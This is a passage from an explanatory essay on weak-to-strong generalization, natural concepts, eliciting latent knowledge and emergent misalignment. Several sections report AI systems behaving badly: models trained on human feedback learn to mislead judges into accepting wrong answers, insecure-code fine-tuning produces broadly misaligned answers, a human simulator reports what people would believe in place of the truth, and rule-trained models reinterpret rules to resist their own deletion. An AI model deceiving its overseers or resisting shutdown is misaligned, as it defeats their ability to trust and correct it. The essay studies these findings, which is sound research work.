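Cancelling |W − S|² and dividing by t gives 2(W − S)·(T − S) ≤ t |T − S|². This holds for every t, however small, so (W − S)·(T − S) can't be positive. The squared distance from W to T is

|W − T|² = |W − S|² + |S − T|² − 2(W − S)·(T − S)

and therefore at least |W − S|² + |S − T|². In other words, the supervisor's error is at least the misfit plus the student's error.

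The proof doesn't depend on what the answers mean, but its assumptions are restrictive. The assumption about mixtures holds if training adjusts only the network's last layer, but generally fails if it adjusts the whole network. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to the usual measure of error for classification. It also partly relaxes the assumption about mixtures by averaging several students, which adds an error term that shrinks as the number of students grows.

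If the student cannot produce the correct answers, misfit can make it less accurate than the supervisor. Suppose the second message in the example is harmless, so the correct scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The supervisor's error is still 0.09, but the student's is 0.165. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the weak and strong models, the misfit closely matched the *loss* in accuracy.

They also used the theorem to choose among eight supervisors for predicting how readily molecules dissolve in fat. The supervisor with the smallest error after subtracting the misfit did produce the best student. But all eight students' errors exceeded the theorem's limit by 0.04 to 0.17, presumably because its assumptions held only approximately.

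A student that can copy its supervisor perfectly has no misfit, so the theorem does not guarantee any improvement. The blog essay *Weak-to-strong generalization* compares copying a supervisor to emulating an old games console, which takes a much more powerful machine than the console. A somewhat stronger student may therefore be unable to imitate its supervisor, but this protection against imitation should weaken as students become much stronger.

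### Students with random features

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies students with no pretraining. The supervisor and student are both two-layer networks. The first layer computes fixed random features, and training adjusts only how the second layer weights them. The supervisor has a few features and learns from correct answers, while the student has many more and learns only from the supervisor's answers.

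The student improves because training fits some patterns in the supervisor's answers much faster than others. For each pattern, the gap between the student and the supervisor closes at a rate proportional to the gap that remains, with a speed λ that depends on the student's features:

d(gap)/dt = −λ × gap, so gap at time t = e^(−λt) × initial gap

A student that starts from zero has therefore learned a share 1 − e^(−λt) of the pattern by time t.

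Suppose there are only two patterns, a fast one with λ = 1 and a slow one with λ = 0.01. The correct answer consists of 1 unit of the fast pattern and none of the slow one. The supervisor's few features can't express this exactly, and it produces 0.9 units of the fast pattern and 0.3 of the slow one. Its squared error is 0.1² + 0.3², or 0.1. If the student's training stops at t = 5, it has learned

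- 99.3% of the supervisor's 0.9 units of the fast pattern, which is 0.894
- 4.9% of the supervisor's 0.3 units of the slow pattern, which is 0.015

The student's squared error is 0.106² + 0.015², about 0.0115, which is roughly a ninth of the supervisor's. If training continues to t = 500, the student also learns nearly all of the slow pattern, and its error rises to 0.099.

Stopping early can only shrink parts of the supervisor's answers, so it can't fully restore what they lack. Medvedev and colleagues prove that the student's error is at least three quarters of the *square* of the supervisor's error, on a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1. In this example, the student's error can't fall below 0.0075.

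For early stopping to help, the patterns that make up the correct answer must also be ones the student learns quickly. If the student learned them slowly and the mistake quickly, stopping early would make it keep the mistake and miss the correct part of the supervisor's answers.

### Supervisors that overfit

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that a student can also correct a flaw in its supervisor's training. They begin with *ridge regression*, which predicts with a weighted sum and penalizes large weights to avoid fitting noise. In their setting, the best size for the penalty is

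noise variance × number of inputs / number of training examples

With 500 inputs, 2,000 examples and a noise variance of 1, this is 0.25. A supervisor with a smaller penalty fits too much noise. The student's penalty shrinks the weights further, which can reduce the resulting error. But if the supervisor's penalty was 0.25 or more, a student with the same kind of penalty cannot do better than the supervisor.

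Moniri and Hassani's other two mechanisms depend on what the student learned in pretraining. In one, the student has learned a direction that resembles the target and penalizes weights in that direction less. If the resemblance is close enough, the student can outperform even a supervisor with the ideal penalty. In the other, the task combines an easy skill with a hard one. Their example is a conversation in an unfamiliar language, which requires vocabulary, grammar and logical reasoning. The supervisor has learned the language but can't reason well. The student can already reason and learns the language from the supervisor, though too much training on the supervisor's answers could make it forget how to reason.

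Both of these mechanisms require the student to have relevant knowledge, but the supervisor doesn't need to have it. In the conversation example, the student does better because it has an ability the supervisor lacks.

A student may be able to outperform its supervisor without any advantage in design or knowledge. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives the supervisor and student the same features, type of model and training rule, with no penalty on the weights. The student can still do better than its supervisor, and whether it does depends only on how many examples the supervisor labels. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) proves that the error of a student with random features and a suitable penalty on its weights can fall faster than its supervisor's as the models and data grow.

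Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, analyse a supervisor whose labels become almost indistinguishable from guesses as the problem grows. Depending on the conditions, a student trained on these labels either succeeds or does no better than guessing.

### Whether shared concepts are necessary

Medvedev and colleagues' student isn't pretrained and its features are random, so it has no concepts in any ordinary sense. Its supervisor's features are also random. Weak-to-strong generalization therefore doesn't require the student to share a concept with its supervisor or with people, and seeing it in a language model is not in itself evidence for the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis.

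Shared concepts may still play a part in large language models, even though weak-to-strong generalization can occur without them. In random networks, training tends to fit smooth, simple functions of the input fastest. Abusiveness is not a simple function of the letters in a message, so pretraining must have made it much easier to learn, perhaps by giving the model a natural concept of it. Early stopping also can't explain why the largest models in Burns and colleagues' study did well with only five examples in a prompt, because prompting doesn't change the weights.

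Different explanations may also apply to different mistakes. A language model could ignore careless labeling errors because training stops early, and correct wrong labels on some slang insults because it has a concept of abuse.

### What natural concepts could add

The theorems assume that the task suits the student, but they don't explain why real tasks would. The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis might explain why. If a concept is useful to many learners, a pretrained model is likely to have a feature for it, so the student would be able to give the correct answers and would learn to do so quickly. And if a concept affects many parts of the world, a single example will often contain several signs of it, including some that the supervisor recognizes.

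The connection is exact in the setting of *co-training*, a method that Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell introduced in 1998. Co-training assumes that each example has two parts, that either part is enough to determine the correct answer, and that the parts are independent once you know that answer. The last two assumptions are the two conditions for a natural latent, redundancy and mediation. Lang and colleagues show that co-training meets the conditions of their theorem for unlabelled examples, with an expansion of 1.

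Suppose, for example, that the labellers see only the messages and the model sees only the recipients' replies. If abusiveness is a natural latent between the two, the model can infer from a reply whether the message was abusive, but nothing else about its wording. Labelling mistakes that depend on whether the message used slang therefore look random to the model. If the labellers mislabel 20% of abusive messages and 20% of acceptable ones, the model's best prediction is an 80% chance of the label "abusive" for replies to abusive messages and a 20% chance for replies to acceptable ones. Rounding these predictions to yes or no gives the intended concept, and more labels only make the result more reliable.

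But the supervisor and the student usually see the same text, so the student can predict the supervisor's mistakes from the slang, even if abusiveness is a perfect natural latent.

### Finding a concept the model already has

*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) is the formal work closest to the argument from natural concepts. It treats a pretrained model as a weighted mixture of concepts and assumes that the intended concept is one of them. The supervisor uses the right concept but applies it badly. In the paper's main example, the concept is talking like a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, the weak model, Falcon 7B, answers in a pirate's voice that it was John Wayne. The correct answer is Paul Newman.

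Fine-tuning on such answers teaches the strong model both the voice and the errors. Keeping the model close to its original state reduces the errors but also weakens the voice. Somerstep and colleagues prove that no compromise between fitting the answers and staying close to the original model avoids both the errors and the weakened voice.

Their alternative is *refinement*. They put some of the weak answers in a prompt, ask the strong model to answer new questions in the same way, and then fine-tune it on its own answers. The prompt changes the weight of each concept by Bayes' rule, as in Xu and Tenenbaum's account of word learning. In this simplified model, the error due to the wrong concepts is at most roughly

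sum over wrong concepts of (wrong concept's weight / right concept's weight) × e^(−ρn)

where n is the number of examples in the prompt. The constant ρ is larger if the supervisor's version of the concept is closer to the intended one. The wrong concepts therefore lose influence exponentially fast.

This closely resembles the argument from natural concepts, in which labels only have to pick out a concept the model already has. But the proof also assumes that the concepts are completely distinct and that the supervisor's faulty version of the right concept doesn't resemble any of the wrong ones. That excludes the most worrying case for the company, in which "abusive, unless the insult is slang" is itself one of the model's concepts. Bayes' rule would then favour that concept, because it fits the examples better.

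In one experiment, GPT-4o mini learned the pirate voice from Llama 2 7B, and another model scored the results out of 10. Refinement scored 7.3 for content and 8.0 for style. Training through a model of intermediate size scored 3.8 for content and 8.4 for style, so the student learned the voice but became much less accurate. Training on a mixture of weak answers and the student's own, in place of the confidence loss, scored 7.9 for content and 2.4 for style. In mathematics, training directly on weak answers often made the strong model worse. Somerstep and colleagues argue that a result should count as weak-to-strong generalization only if the student beats both its supervisor and its own untrained version.

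The follow-up, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025), is less optimistic about refinement. The strong model lacks exact information about how the supervisor's answers are faulty, so it sometimes mistakes one concept for another. The refined answers then still contain some of the wrong concepts, and collecting more answers doesn't remove the error.

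They prove that an idealized procedure could avoid this:

1. Identify the separate concepts in the strong model's answers.
2. Identify the concepts in the weak model's answers, and how often each occurs.
3. Match each weak concept to the nearest strong one.
4. Use the strong model's version of each concept as often as the weak model uses its own version.

In a small test with two personas, researchers grouped the strong model's answers into clusters and fine-tuned the model on the cluster nearest to the weak supervisor's answers. The model learned the persona without losing accuracy. With refinement, it also kept its accuracy but only partly learned the persona.

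The matching step works only if each weak concept is closer to its strong counterpart than to any other concept. The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis would give a reason to expect this, since it implies few intermediate cases between concepts. The condition is much less likely to hold for a concept like "abusive" if the strong model has many slightly different versions of it.

### Predictions that would separate the accounts

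Researchers could compare a natural concept, such as "abusive", with a contrived one, such as "mentions an animal or has an odd number of commas". They should choose the two so that the student can reach the same accuracy on both when it has plenty of correct labels, and so that the supervisor's mistakes are equally common and predictable. If naturalness matters, the student should recover more of the performance gap for "abusive". The expansion and misfit accounts predict a difference only if the two tasks differ in expansion or misfit. Researchers shouldn't also match the concepts on how easily a probe can read them from the student, because that would remove the advantage that natural concepts are supposed to have.

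Charikar and colleagues tested contrived targets, which were random combinations of a randomly generated network's outputs that no person would have a name for. They pretrained the students on ten other tasks built from the same network, and the students still beat their supervisors by about as much as the misfit. So a target doesn't have to be natural to humans if the student has learned from tasks with the same underlying structure. But the experiment included no natural targets, so it doesn't show whether those would have worked better.

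Another test uses students without pretraining. Oh and colleagues' digit network started from random weights and still beat its supervisor, so some of the effect can come from the data and the training procedure alone. For a language task, researchers could train the same network on the same faulty labels twice, once from pretrained weights and once from random weights. If both versions recovered similar shares of their own performance gaps, existing concepts could explain little of the effect. A large difference would show that pretraining matters, but not that *natural* concepts are the reason.

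The company could also remove every message that contains both slang and an ordinary insult. A student that has to learn the slang from those messages should then lose most of its advantage over the labellers, but removing them should make little difference to a student that already has a concept of abuse that covers slang.

The most direct test of the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis would be to train many models separately, count how many have an easily readable feature for each of many concepts, and measure how much of the performance gap a student recovers on each concept. The hypothesis predicts more recovery for concepts that more models share. If this relationship disappeared after controlling for how easily the student's own feature can be read, sharing would matter only as a sign that the student is likely to have the concept. Some of the models should be trained on very different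 data, because models trained on the same text may also share features for common human mistakes.

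## Which of the concepts that fit the labels training selects

The main objection to the argument from natural concepts is that, even if models learn natural concepts, "what a person would say" may be one of them. Where the labellers are wrong, a model that used this concept would match their labels better than one that judged whether a message is abusive.

Wentworth accepted this point in the discussion under *Alignment By Default*, and it is strongest for mistakes that most people make. For example, the belief that you can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon appears in quizzes, travel brochures and old schoolbooks, so a model that predicts this text has to learn the popular belief as well as the fact.

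### The human simulator

In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center gave the objection its best-known form, in a report called Eliciting Latent Knowledge. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and understands what happens there better than people do. Its developers want it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They train it on cases where people have watched the camera footage and feel sure of the answer. Two rules fit these cases equally well:

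- A *direct translator* finds what the model itself knows about the diamond and puts it into words.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the footage would believe, and gives that as the answer.

If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the direct translator reports a theft and the human simulator reports that the diamond is still there.

The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis, if true, would shorten the direct translator, which is the intended rule. If the model keeps track of the vault in terms of objects such as diamonds, the translator only has to pick out the right feature. If the model uses concepts unlike ours, the translation could be so complicated that simulating a person is simpler. But the hypothesis would not make the human simulator longer, since "person" and "belief" are about as natural as "diamond".

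The developers must also choose which questions to train on. Suppose the human simulator takes 40 more bits to specify than the truth, and people answer 5% of the training questions wrongly in ways the simulator predicts. By the same arithmetic as for the labellers' rule, the simulator gives the shorter total description after about 140 labels. If the developers instead keep only questions that people always get right, only the lengths of the two rules matter. Keeping only those questions is better, but someone has to be able to identify them.

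A human simulator would still be useful because it would answer as well as a person with the same evidence, which may be all the company needs for abusive messages. But it would not pass on information that the model has and people lack, and getting that information is the main reason to want a strong model to improve on its supervisors.

A reader of Wentworth's essay suggested finding the features for what people say and removing them while the model learns from the labels, so that the real concept would be the best one left. The reader didn't expect this to work. One difficulty is that people are mostly right about what is abusive, so the features for what people say would overlap heavily with those for the real concept, and removing them would probably damage it.

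### Imitating people and imitating small models

Burns and colleagues warn that students may copy more mistakes when their supervisors are people instead of small models, an issue they call *imitation saliency*. A future model will probably have salient features for human behaviour, whereas their students may have had no features that helped to predict a small language model's errors. Ordinary text contains many descriptions of people's mistakes but hardly any of the mistakes a small language model makes on science questions.

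They name a second difference, *pretraining leakage*. The students were pretrained on plenty of text in which people handle similar tasks well, so good answers were already familiar to them. If a model knew more than people do, its pretraining text would contain no examples of people expressing the extra knowledge, which might make that knowledge harder to draw out.

Both differences make the published results look better than they should, because small supervisors make the labeller's rule unusually hard to learn and leakage makes the intended concept unusually easy to learn. Nobody knows how large the combined effect is. Researchers could estimate the effect of small supervisors by training two copies of a student on equally accurate labels, one set with mistakes typical of people and the other with mistakes typical of a small model. If imitation salience matters, the copy trained on the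 human mistakes should recover less of the performance gap.

### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, set the truth directly against a character's opinion. They took eight language models and 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, and fine-tuned each model separately on each set, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Every prompt named a character. When the character was Alice, the training label was correct. When it was Bob, the label followed a systematic mistake:

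- Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high.
- He calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.
- He thinks a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich.

The team then trained linear probes on the models' internal activations for Alice's prompts. Alice is always right, so a probe that predicts her labels might be detecting either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give for this character. The two differ on Bob's prompts, so the experiment is a small version of the vault problem.

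In the middle layers, the probes mostly tracked the truth. Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by how often it ranked a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap between the score for Bob's untruthful answers and the score for Alice's truthful ones. In a harder test, they trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe scored 0.79, about 75% of the way from the 0.53 that Bob's answers would have given to the ceiling of 0.87. Stronger models tended to do better.

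In later layers, though, some probes followed what the model was about to say. The network contained both readings of Alice's labels, and which one a probe found depended on the layer. The researchers got good results by choosing the earliest layer that worked nearly as well as any other on Alice's questions, which requires no labels for Bob. Varied wording also made the truth harder to find. For one model, Mistral 7B, average recovery across methods fell from 63% to 41% when the prompts came in many styles, although the model's own answers were not much worse.

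Two of the methods used no labels and instead searched for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite answers. The directions they found rarely matched the model's output instead of the truth, but these methods were less accurate, recovering 54% of the gap in the harder test. Because they needed no answers, the researchers could also train them on Bob's hard questions. Doing so lowered recovery to 15% for one method and 36% for the other, although being able to use those questions should have been an advantage. Bob's opinions are also consistent under negation, so consistency alone can't identify the truth.

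These results support the premise that a model has a readable feature for the intended concept. Even after a model had been trained to give wrong answers on Bob's prompts, a probe fitted with correct labels could read the right answer from it nearly as well on those prompts as on Alice's. But the results count against the conclusion that a model will *use* the concept. Bob's labels taught most of the models to give Bob's answers, and the knowledge they retained did not influence their output.

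The design was also easier than a real case. Each model learned from Alice's correct labels as well as Bob's, which favoured representing the truth in a convenient form. A company whose labellers all have the same blind spot has no correct labels like Alice's to train on. But it may be able to notice a problem without reading the truth out of the model. Mallen and colleagues built a detector that learned what the probes' outputs across all layers normally look like on Alice's easy questions. It then distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with a score of up to 0.95, without having seen any of Bob's examples.

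The models had trouble learning some of Bob's mistakes, which Mallen and colleagues compare to weak-to-strong generalization. These mistakes include believing that the most populous city in a region is its capital, and that anyone who shares the author's first name wrote the book. For capitals, a probe trained on Bob's labels still scored 0.89 at predicting the truth, against a ceiling of 0.93. But the largest city often is the capital, so Bob's labels were probably not wrong often enough to make this a good example of a model sticking to the intended concept.

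### Cows on beaches

A wrong rule can also come from the choice of examples. Most photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand, so a classifier may learn to classify by the background. The background is spuriously correlated with the label, like the number 2 in Lovering and colleagues' sequences. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, worked out when a student avoids such a rule.

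Two collections of images matter in their analysis, the one that trains the supervisor and the one that the supervisor labels for the student. Let *l* be the share of animals on unusual backgrounds in the first collection, *u* the share in the second and *t* the share in the test. In the simplest case, the student's background features have nothing in common with the supervisor's, and it gets plenty of labels. The errors are then proportional to

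supervisor: a + m × (t − l)²

student: 1 + m × (u − l)²

The number *a* is at least 2 and grows with the number of background features the supervisor mixes into its judgement. The number *m* measures how different the two kinds of background look to the supervisor.

Suppose a = 2, m = 20, l = 0.4 and t = 0.5. The supervisor's error is 2.2. If the student's images have the same mix as the supervisor's, with u = 0.4, the student's error is 1. If 10% of them have unusual backgrounds, its error is 1 + 20 × 0.09, or 2.8, which is worse than the supervisor's. More labels would not help. This student can't copy the way the supervisor's answers vary with the background, so it learns their average over its own images. The supervisor is most reliable for the average background it trained on, and a different mix moves the student away from that average.

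Both models in this theory could express the correct rule, and the supervisor falls short only because its training labels were noisy. Liu and colleagues therefore also tested real image models on four datasets, including one of birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds and one of faces in which age was correlated with gender. They froze the pretrained networks and trained only the final classifier.

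When the supervisor had learned from balanced images, students did better the more balanced their own images were. Students of a supervisor that had learned from heavily skewed images still beat it on average, but their lead shrank as the researchers made the students' images more balanced. The supervisor and the test stayed the same, so the lead shrank because the more balanced images made the students worse.

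This is surprising, because balancing the data is a standard remedy for spurious correlations. A plausible explanation is that the supervisor makes most of its mistakes on the unusual images, so adding more of those images adds more mistakes. The company could run into the same trouble if it noticed that slang was rare in its training data and sent its labellers a few thousand extra messages full of slang. It would then be collecting more of the labels that teach the model to ignore slang insults.

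Liu and colleagues propose a partial remedy that doesn't require knowing which images are unusual. After ordinary training, they retrain the student on only the examples about which it is most confident, with a gentler penalty for disagreeing with a label:

penalty = (1 − p^q) / q

Here *p* is the probability the student assigns to the supervisor's label, and *q* is a setting between 0 and 1. As *q* approaches 0, this becomes the usual penalty, which is 4.6 when *p* is 1%. With *q* = 1, the penalty for the same label is only 0.99, so labels that the student considers very unlikely have much less effect on its training. The remedy raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, with mean relative improvements of 4% to 12% depending on the collection. When the supervisor was biased and the student's images were balanced, choosing the confident examples was the more important step, and it worked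 partly by dropping many of the unusual images.

The theory also implies that a student gains more when it represents backgrounds differently from its supervisor. Liu and colleagues connect this with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, suggesting that models may agree about cows and camels but still represent their typical settings differently. A student therefore needs to converge with its supervisor on the concept of a cow, but is better off not converging on which settings the supervisor associates with cows. Language models learn from human writing, which conveys both the concept and the associations.

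### Approval and truth

Developers who train chatbots on people's preferences want good answers, but the labels record which answers people liked. Mallen and colleagues cite 2023 work by Mrinank Sharma and others showing that AI assistants tend to agree with users' misconceptions, and they think reliance on human feedback is probably the cause. You would expect this *sycophancy* if training had taught the models to seek approval. The evidence isn't conclusive, since pretraining text also contains many examples of people agreeing with each other.

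A 2024 experiment by Jiaxin Wen and others separated the two targets more directly. They trained models on human feedback for reading comprehension and programming, then gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. The training made the models better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose by 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming. More time for careful checking would presumably have narrowed the difference, but the result still fits the objection well because the training changed exactly what the labels measured.

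### Bad code and bad character

Truth and approval give different labels for some training examples, but training also selects among rules that fit every label and differ only in how broadly they apply. The best-known case is *emergent misalignment*. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples of an assistant writing insecure code. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time.

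*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on that study, points out that the effect did not appear in two controls, one using secure code and the other using insecure code framed as educational. The second control is more revealing because it also taught the models to write insecure code. Such code is helpful in a lesson but harmful when an assistant slips it to an unsuspecting user. Training on code evidently taught the models something very abstract about the assistant's motives or character.

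The training examples fit a narrow rule, "write insecure code", as well as a general one, "do harm". In 2026 Anna Soligo and colleagues argued that the general rule is easier to learn. They could train models to misbehave on a single subject only by adding a penalty for changing the models' behaviour elsewhere. The models that learned the general rule fitted the training data better and were more robust to changes in their weights. The general rule's shorter description would explain these results.

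This is partly encouraging for the argument from natural concepts. If fine-tuning tends to produce broad rules built from features a model already has, then labels on a few kinds of abuse could teach the model to recognize abuse in general, including kinds no labeller saw. But nobody in these experiments was trying to teach general harmfulness. The examples showed a narrow habit, and training produced the broad rule because it was easier to learn. The teacher's intentions affect the result only through the choice of examples. If labellers excuse slang insults, their labels might likewise teach a model to be lenient about insults of every kind, which would be worse than copying the labellers' rule exactly.

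Researchers still disagree about how general the "general" rule is. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the bad behaviour spreads mainly to prompts that resemble the training data. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, in 12 combinations of model and training data. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 prompts that people had sent to chatbots was from the centre of the training prompts in the model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, another AI model rated how evil the answers were. Nearer prompts got more evil answers. The average rank correlation between distance and evil rating was −0.73, where −1 would mean that a nearer prompt always got a more evil answer. Before the harmful training, the correlation was −0.07.

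That correlation is strong partly because Li and colleagues averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances and reported the best layer for each model. Distance therefore predicts the answer to a single prompt less well than −0.73 suggests. Open-ended prompts, which leave more room for an evil answer, also tended to be nearer to the three sets of advice, and this may explain part of the correlation. It doesn't explain the result for insecure code, where open-endedness had no such relation to distance.

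In other experiments, they changed the format of some of the training data without changing what it taught, turning bad medical advice into computer functions and insecure code into advice. The advice format produced considerably more misalignment than the code format, and changing the format lowered the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%. These results are harder to explain away, because the format should have mattered less if training simply switched on a concept of harm.

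They also tested an earlier finding that models trained on different bad examples end up with nearly the same internal direction for misalignment. They compared directions by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In one model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but the directions from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made its answers *more* misaligned.

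This counts against the simplest version of the account, because a natural concept of harm should be the same whichever examples bring it out. It doesn't refute that version, since two different directions in the middle of a network could still lead to the same concept in later layers. Most likely, fine-tuning teaches a rule that is broader than the examples require but narrower than "be evil", and how far it generalizes depends on what the model already treats as similar. For the company, what the model learns about slang would then generalize most to messages that resemble the mislabelled ones.

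Surface details can mislead researchers too. In the experiments of *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples at first seemed enough to undo the misalignment. Most of this apparent change of character came from a difference in response length, and changing length is about the simplest rule a model can learn. Once the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the meaning, they could repeatedly push the models into misalignment and back.

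### What favours the intended concept

Training is most likely to select the intended concept when there are few labels and the labellers' mistakes are hard to predict from the messages. With few labels, the choice of examples matters a lot. A slang insult that an expert has marked as abusive provides evidence against the labellers' rule that a thousand additional ordinary insults would not. If no expert is available, the company may do better to leave slang out of the labelled data than to ask people who will label it wrongly.

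It also helps if the model has a poor representation of the labeller's habits, but this is the hardest condition to arrange when the labellers are people. Someone with private quirks may be a safer labeller than a typical person who makes the same number of mistakes, because the model already represents the typical person's mistakes. This advantage lasts only until the model has seen enough labels to learn the quirks. Developers could also remove text about human error from the pretraining data, but much of that text consists of people correcting one another, and the model uses it to learn what they meant.

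## Whether human values are natural, and whether a known concept becomes a goal

Abusiveness is a more modest target than the one in Wentworth's essay, which was about whether faulty feedback could teach a system what people value in general. For that, the model also needs a simple feature for human values, and training has to make that feature guide the model's actions as well as its predictions.

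### Values and the things people value

Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* argues by analogy that human values may be a natural concept. "Tree" is a natural concept, and the information in it divides into roughly separate parts, one of which is how trees branch. "Human" is natural too, and human values might be one of its parts. Wentworth thinks they could still be natural even though evolution assembled them from miscellaneous habits that helped our ancestors reproduce, since the biology of a tree is just as messy.

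In later comments, he distinguished human values from their *inputs*, the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people. He was "pretty confident" that the inputs are natural, since nobody cares about quantum fields or random collections of atoms. He was much less confident about the values themselves, because cultures agree far more about what counts as a tree than about what matters in life. He said nearly everyone he had talked to about the essay had missed this.

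The misunderstanding affects the essay's best-known number, the 70% chance that predictive systems will have a simple feature for human values. The essay does say "human values", but Wentworth later explained that the 70% was the chance that the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis is true and the *inputs* to human values are natural. By then he had raised it to at least 85%. On the corrected meaning, multiplying this number by his 10–20% to get the overall chance of success leaves out the chance that a system with natural concepts for the inputs has a simple feature for the values.

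That chance may be higher than it seems, because the values don't have to be natural. Wentworth told Kosoy that his argument only requires that they add little complexity for a system that has already learned many natural abstractions. Suppose people care about 50 things and the model has a feature for each. If identifying each feature takes 20 bits, the list takes 1,000 bits. Rating the importance of each item on a 32-point scale takes another 5 bits per item, or 250 bits. Two cultures that cared about the same things in different proportions would still share 1,000 of the 1,250 bits.

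A description of 1,250 bits is tiny compared with describing human values from scratch, but it is long for the argument about noisy labels. In the earlier case, where 20% of the labels are wrong and half of those errors are systematic, the window exists only if the labeller's extra clause takes at least 91% as many bits as the intended concept. That is about 1,140 bits, and few blind spots are that complicated. The longer the description of human values, the more likely it is that a model trained on faulty feedback will learn the raters' mistakes along with the values.

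### Disagreement about values

People who disagree about how much liberty to give up for safety must share the concept of liberty to have the argument. We would expect roughly this if the inputs to values were natural and the trade-offs between them weren't.

Language models show a similar pattern. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI prioritized different values. The models learned from much the same human writing, so they presumably have similar concepts of these values. Differences in how their developers trained them probably explain much of the difference in priorities.

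The phrase "human values" is vague, and one commenter on Wentworth's essay distinguished two meanings. The first is whatever an ideal philosopher would conclude after a very long period of reflection. The commenter could see ten examples of this and still not recognize it, so a few labels would be unlikely to identify it. The second is whatever people mean when they use the phrase. A language model surely has a feature for this, but the commenter considered the usage contradictory and incoherent. The commenter expected that a system pursuing "human values" in the sense of the average YouTube video would produce a lot of performative virtue and very little improvement in the world.

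Even one person's values can be hard to identify. Another reader of the essay thinks it is good to eat less but also wants to overeat, so they alternate between bingeing and fasting. A model that predicted this behaviour perfectly might represent the whole cycle as what the reader values, even though the reader endorses only eating less. More data about the reader's meals would not determine which desire to count as a value.

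The same discussion produced a quick test for naturalness, which is whether people can usually tell what you mean from a few examples, without a definition. "Human values" seemed to pass easily. But a concept can pass and still be incoherent. For example, most people think they can imagine a voting system that satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions, but the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no system can satisfy all of them. "What humanity wants" could be incoherent in the same way.

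A concept also has to be more exact when it is a goal than when people use it to communicate. One commenter predicted that networks trained on different data would disagree about whether logs, saplings, petrified trees and plastic Christmas trees are trees. This disagreement hardly matters when you are describing a park, but it would matter a great deal if you had asked a system to produce as many trees as possible on a fixed budget, since the plastic ones might be cheapest.

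### Honesty and corrigibility

Developers might do better with a narrower target than "human values". The commenter who separated the two meanings of that phrase suggested concepts such as following human norms or trying to do what the programmer wants.

Honesty is probably the most natural of the values usually considered. Any agent that gets information from others has a reason to track whether they say what they believe, so very different learners should find the concept useful. It also has a short description for a model that already has features for "say" and "believe". White lies and misleading silences are unclear cases, however, and training might still produce a human simulator, which gives the answer a person would believe. Honesty also doesn't guarantee accurate beliefs, since a system could convince itself of convenient but false conclusions and report them honestly.

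*Corrigibility* is a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Wentworth thinks it plausible, but not certain, that this is a natural concept. If it is, he thinks his argument should work for corrigibility under much the same assumptions as for human values. Corrigibility is an attractive target because the system would only need to know who is in charge and what they have decided, not what is good.

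Corrigibility, or accepting correction, may be quite a natural concept even if it isn't a natural behaviour. It conflicts with most other goals, because a system will usually achieve less of what it is pursuing if somebody switches it off. Corrigibility therefore has to override the system's other goals, and a capable system may find ways to interpret the requirement so that it doesn't apply. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better*, a news report on a 2026 training experiment, models that had learned only a list of rules tended to reinterpret them to justify harmful behaviour. For example, they might treat their own deletion as the kind of irreversible action that a rule was supposed to prevent.

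### Soares on kindness

In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), Soares argued against the hope that an AI system will become kind if it has to get along with others during training, or if its developers reward friendliness. He tentatively attributed a view of this sort to Wentworth and several others.

Kindness spread among our ancestors because kind people had more children, presumably because they found it easier to form alliances. But Soares points out that caring about your allies is only one way to win their trust. You could also build a reputation for honesty, or make your thinking easy for them to inspect. Human kindness also has many details, such as how long patience lasts and which kinds of cheating end it. A mind very unlike ours might fill in those details so differently that we wouldn't recognize the result as kindness.

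Empathy may depend on how human brains work. Soares finds it plausible that people use the same mental machinery to understand others as they use to understand themselves, which would make it easy to feel someone else's pain. An AI system might use entirely separate machinery to model people and never develop empathy. He compares assuming that all minds resemble ours to knowing only biology and expecting every powerful machine, even a lorry, to taste good if cooked for long enough, as a horse would.

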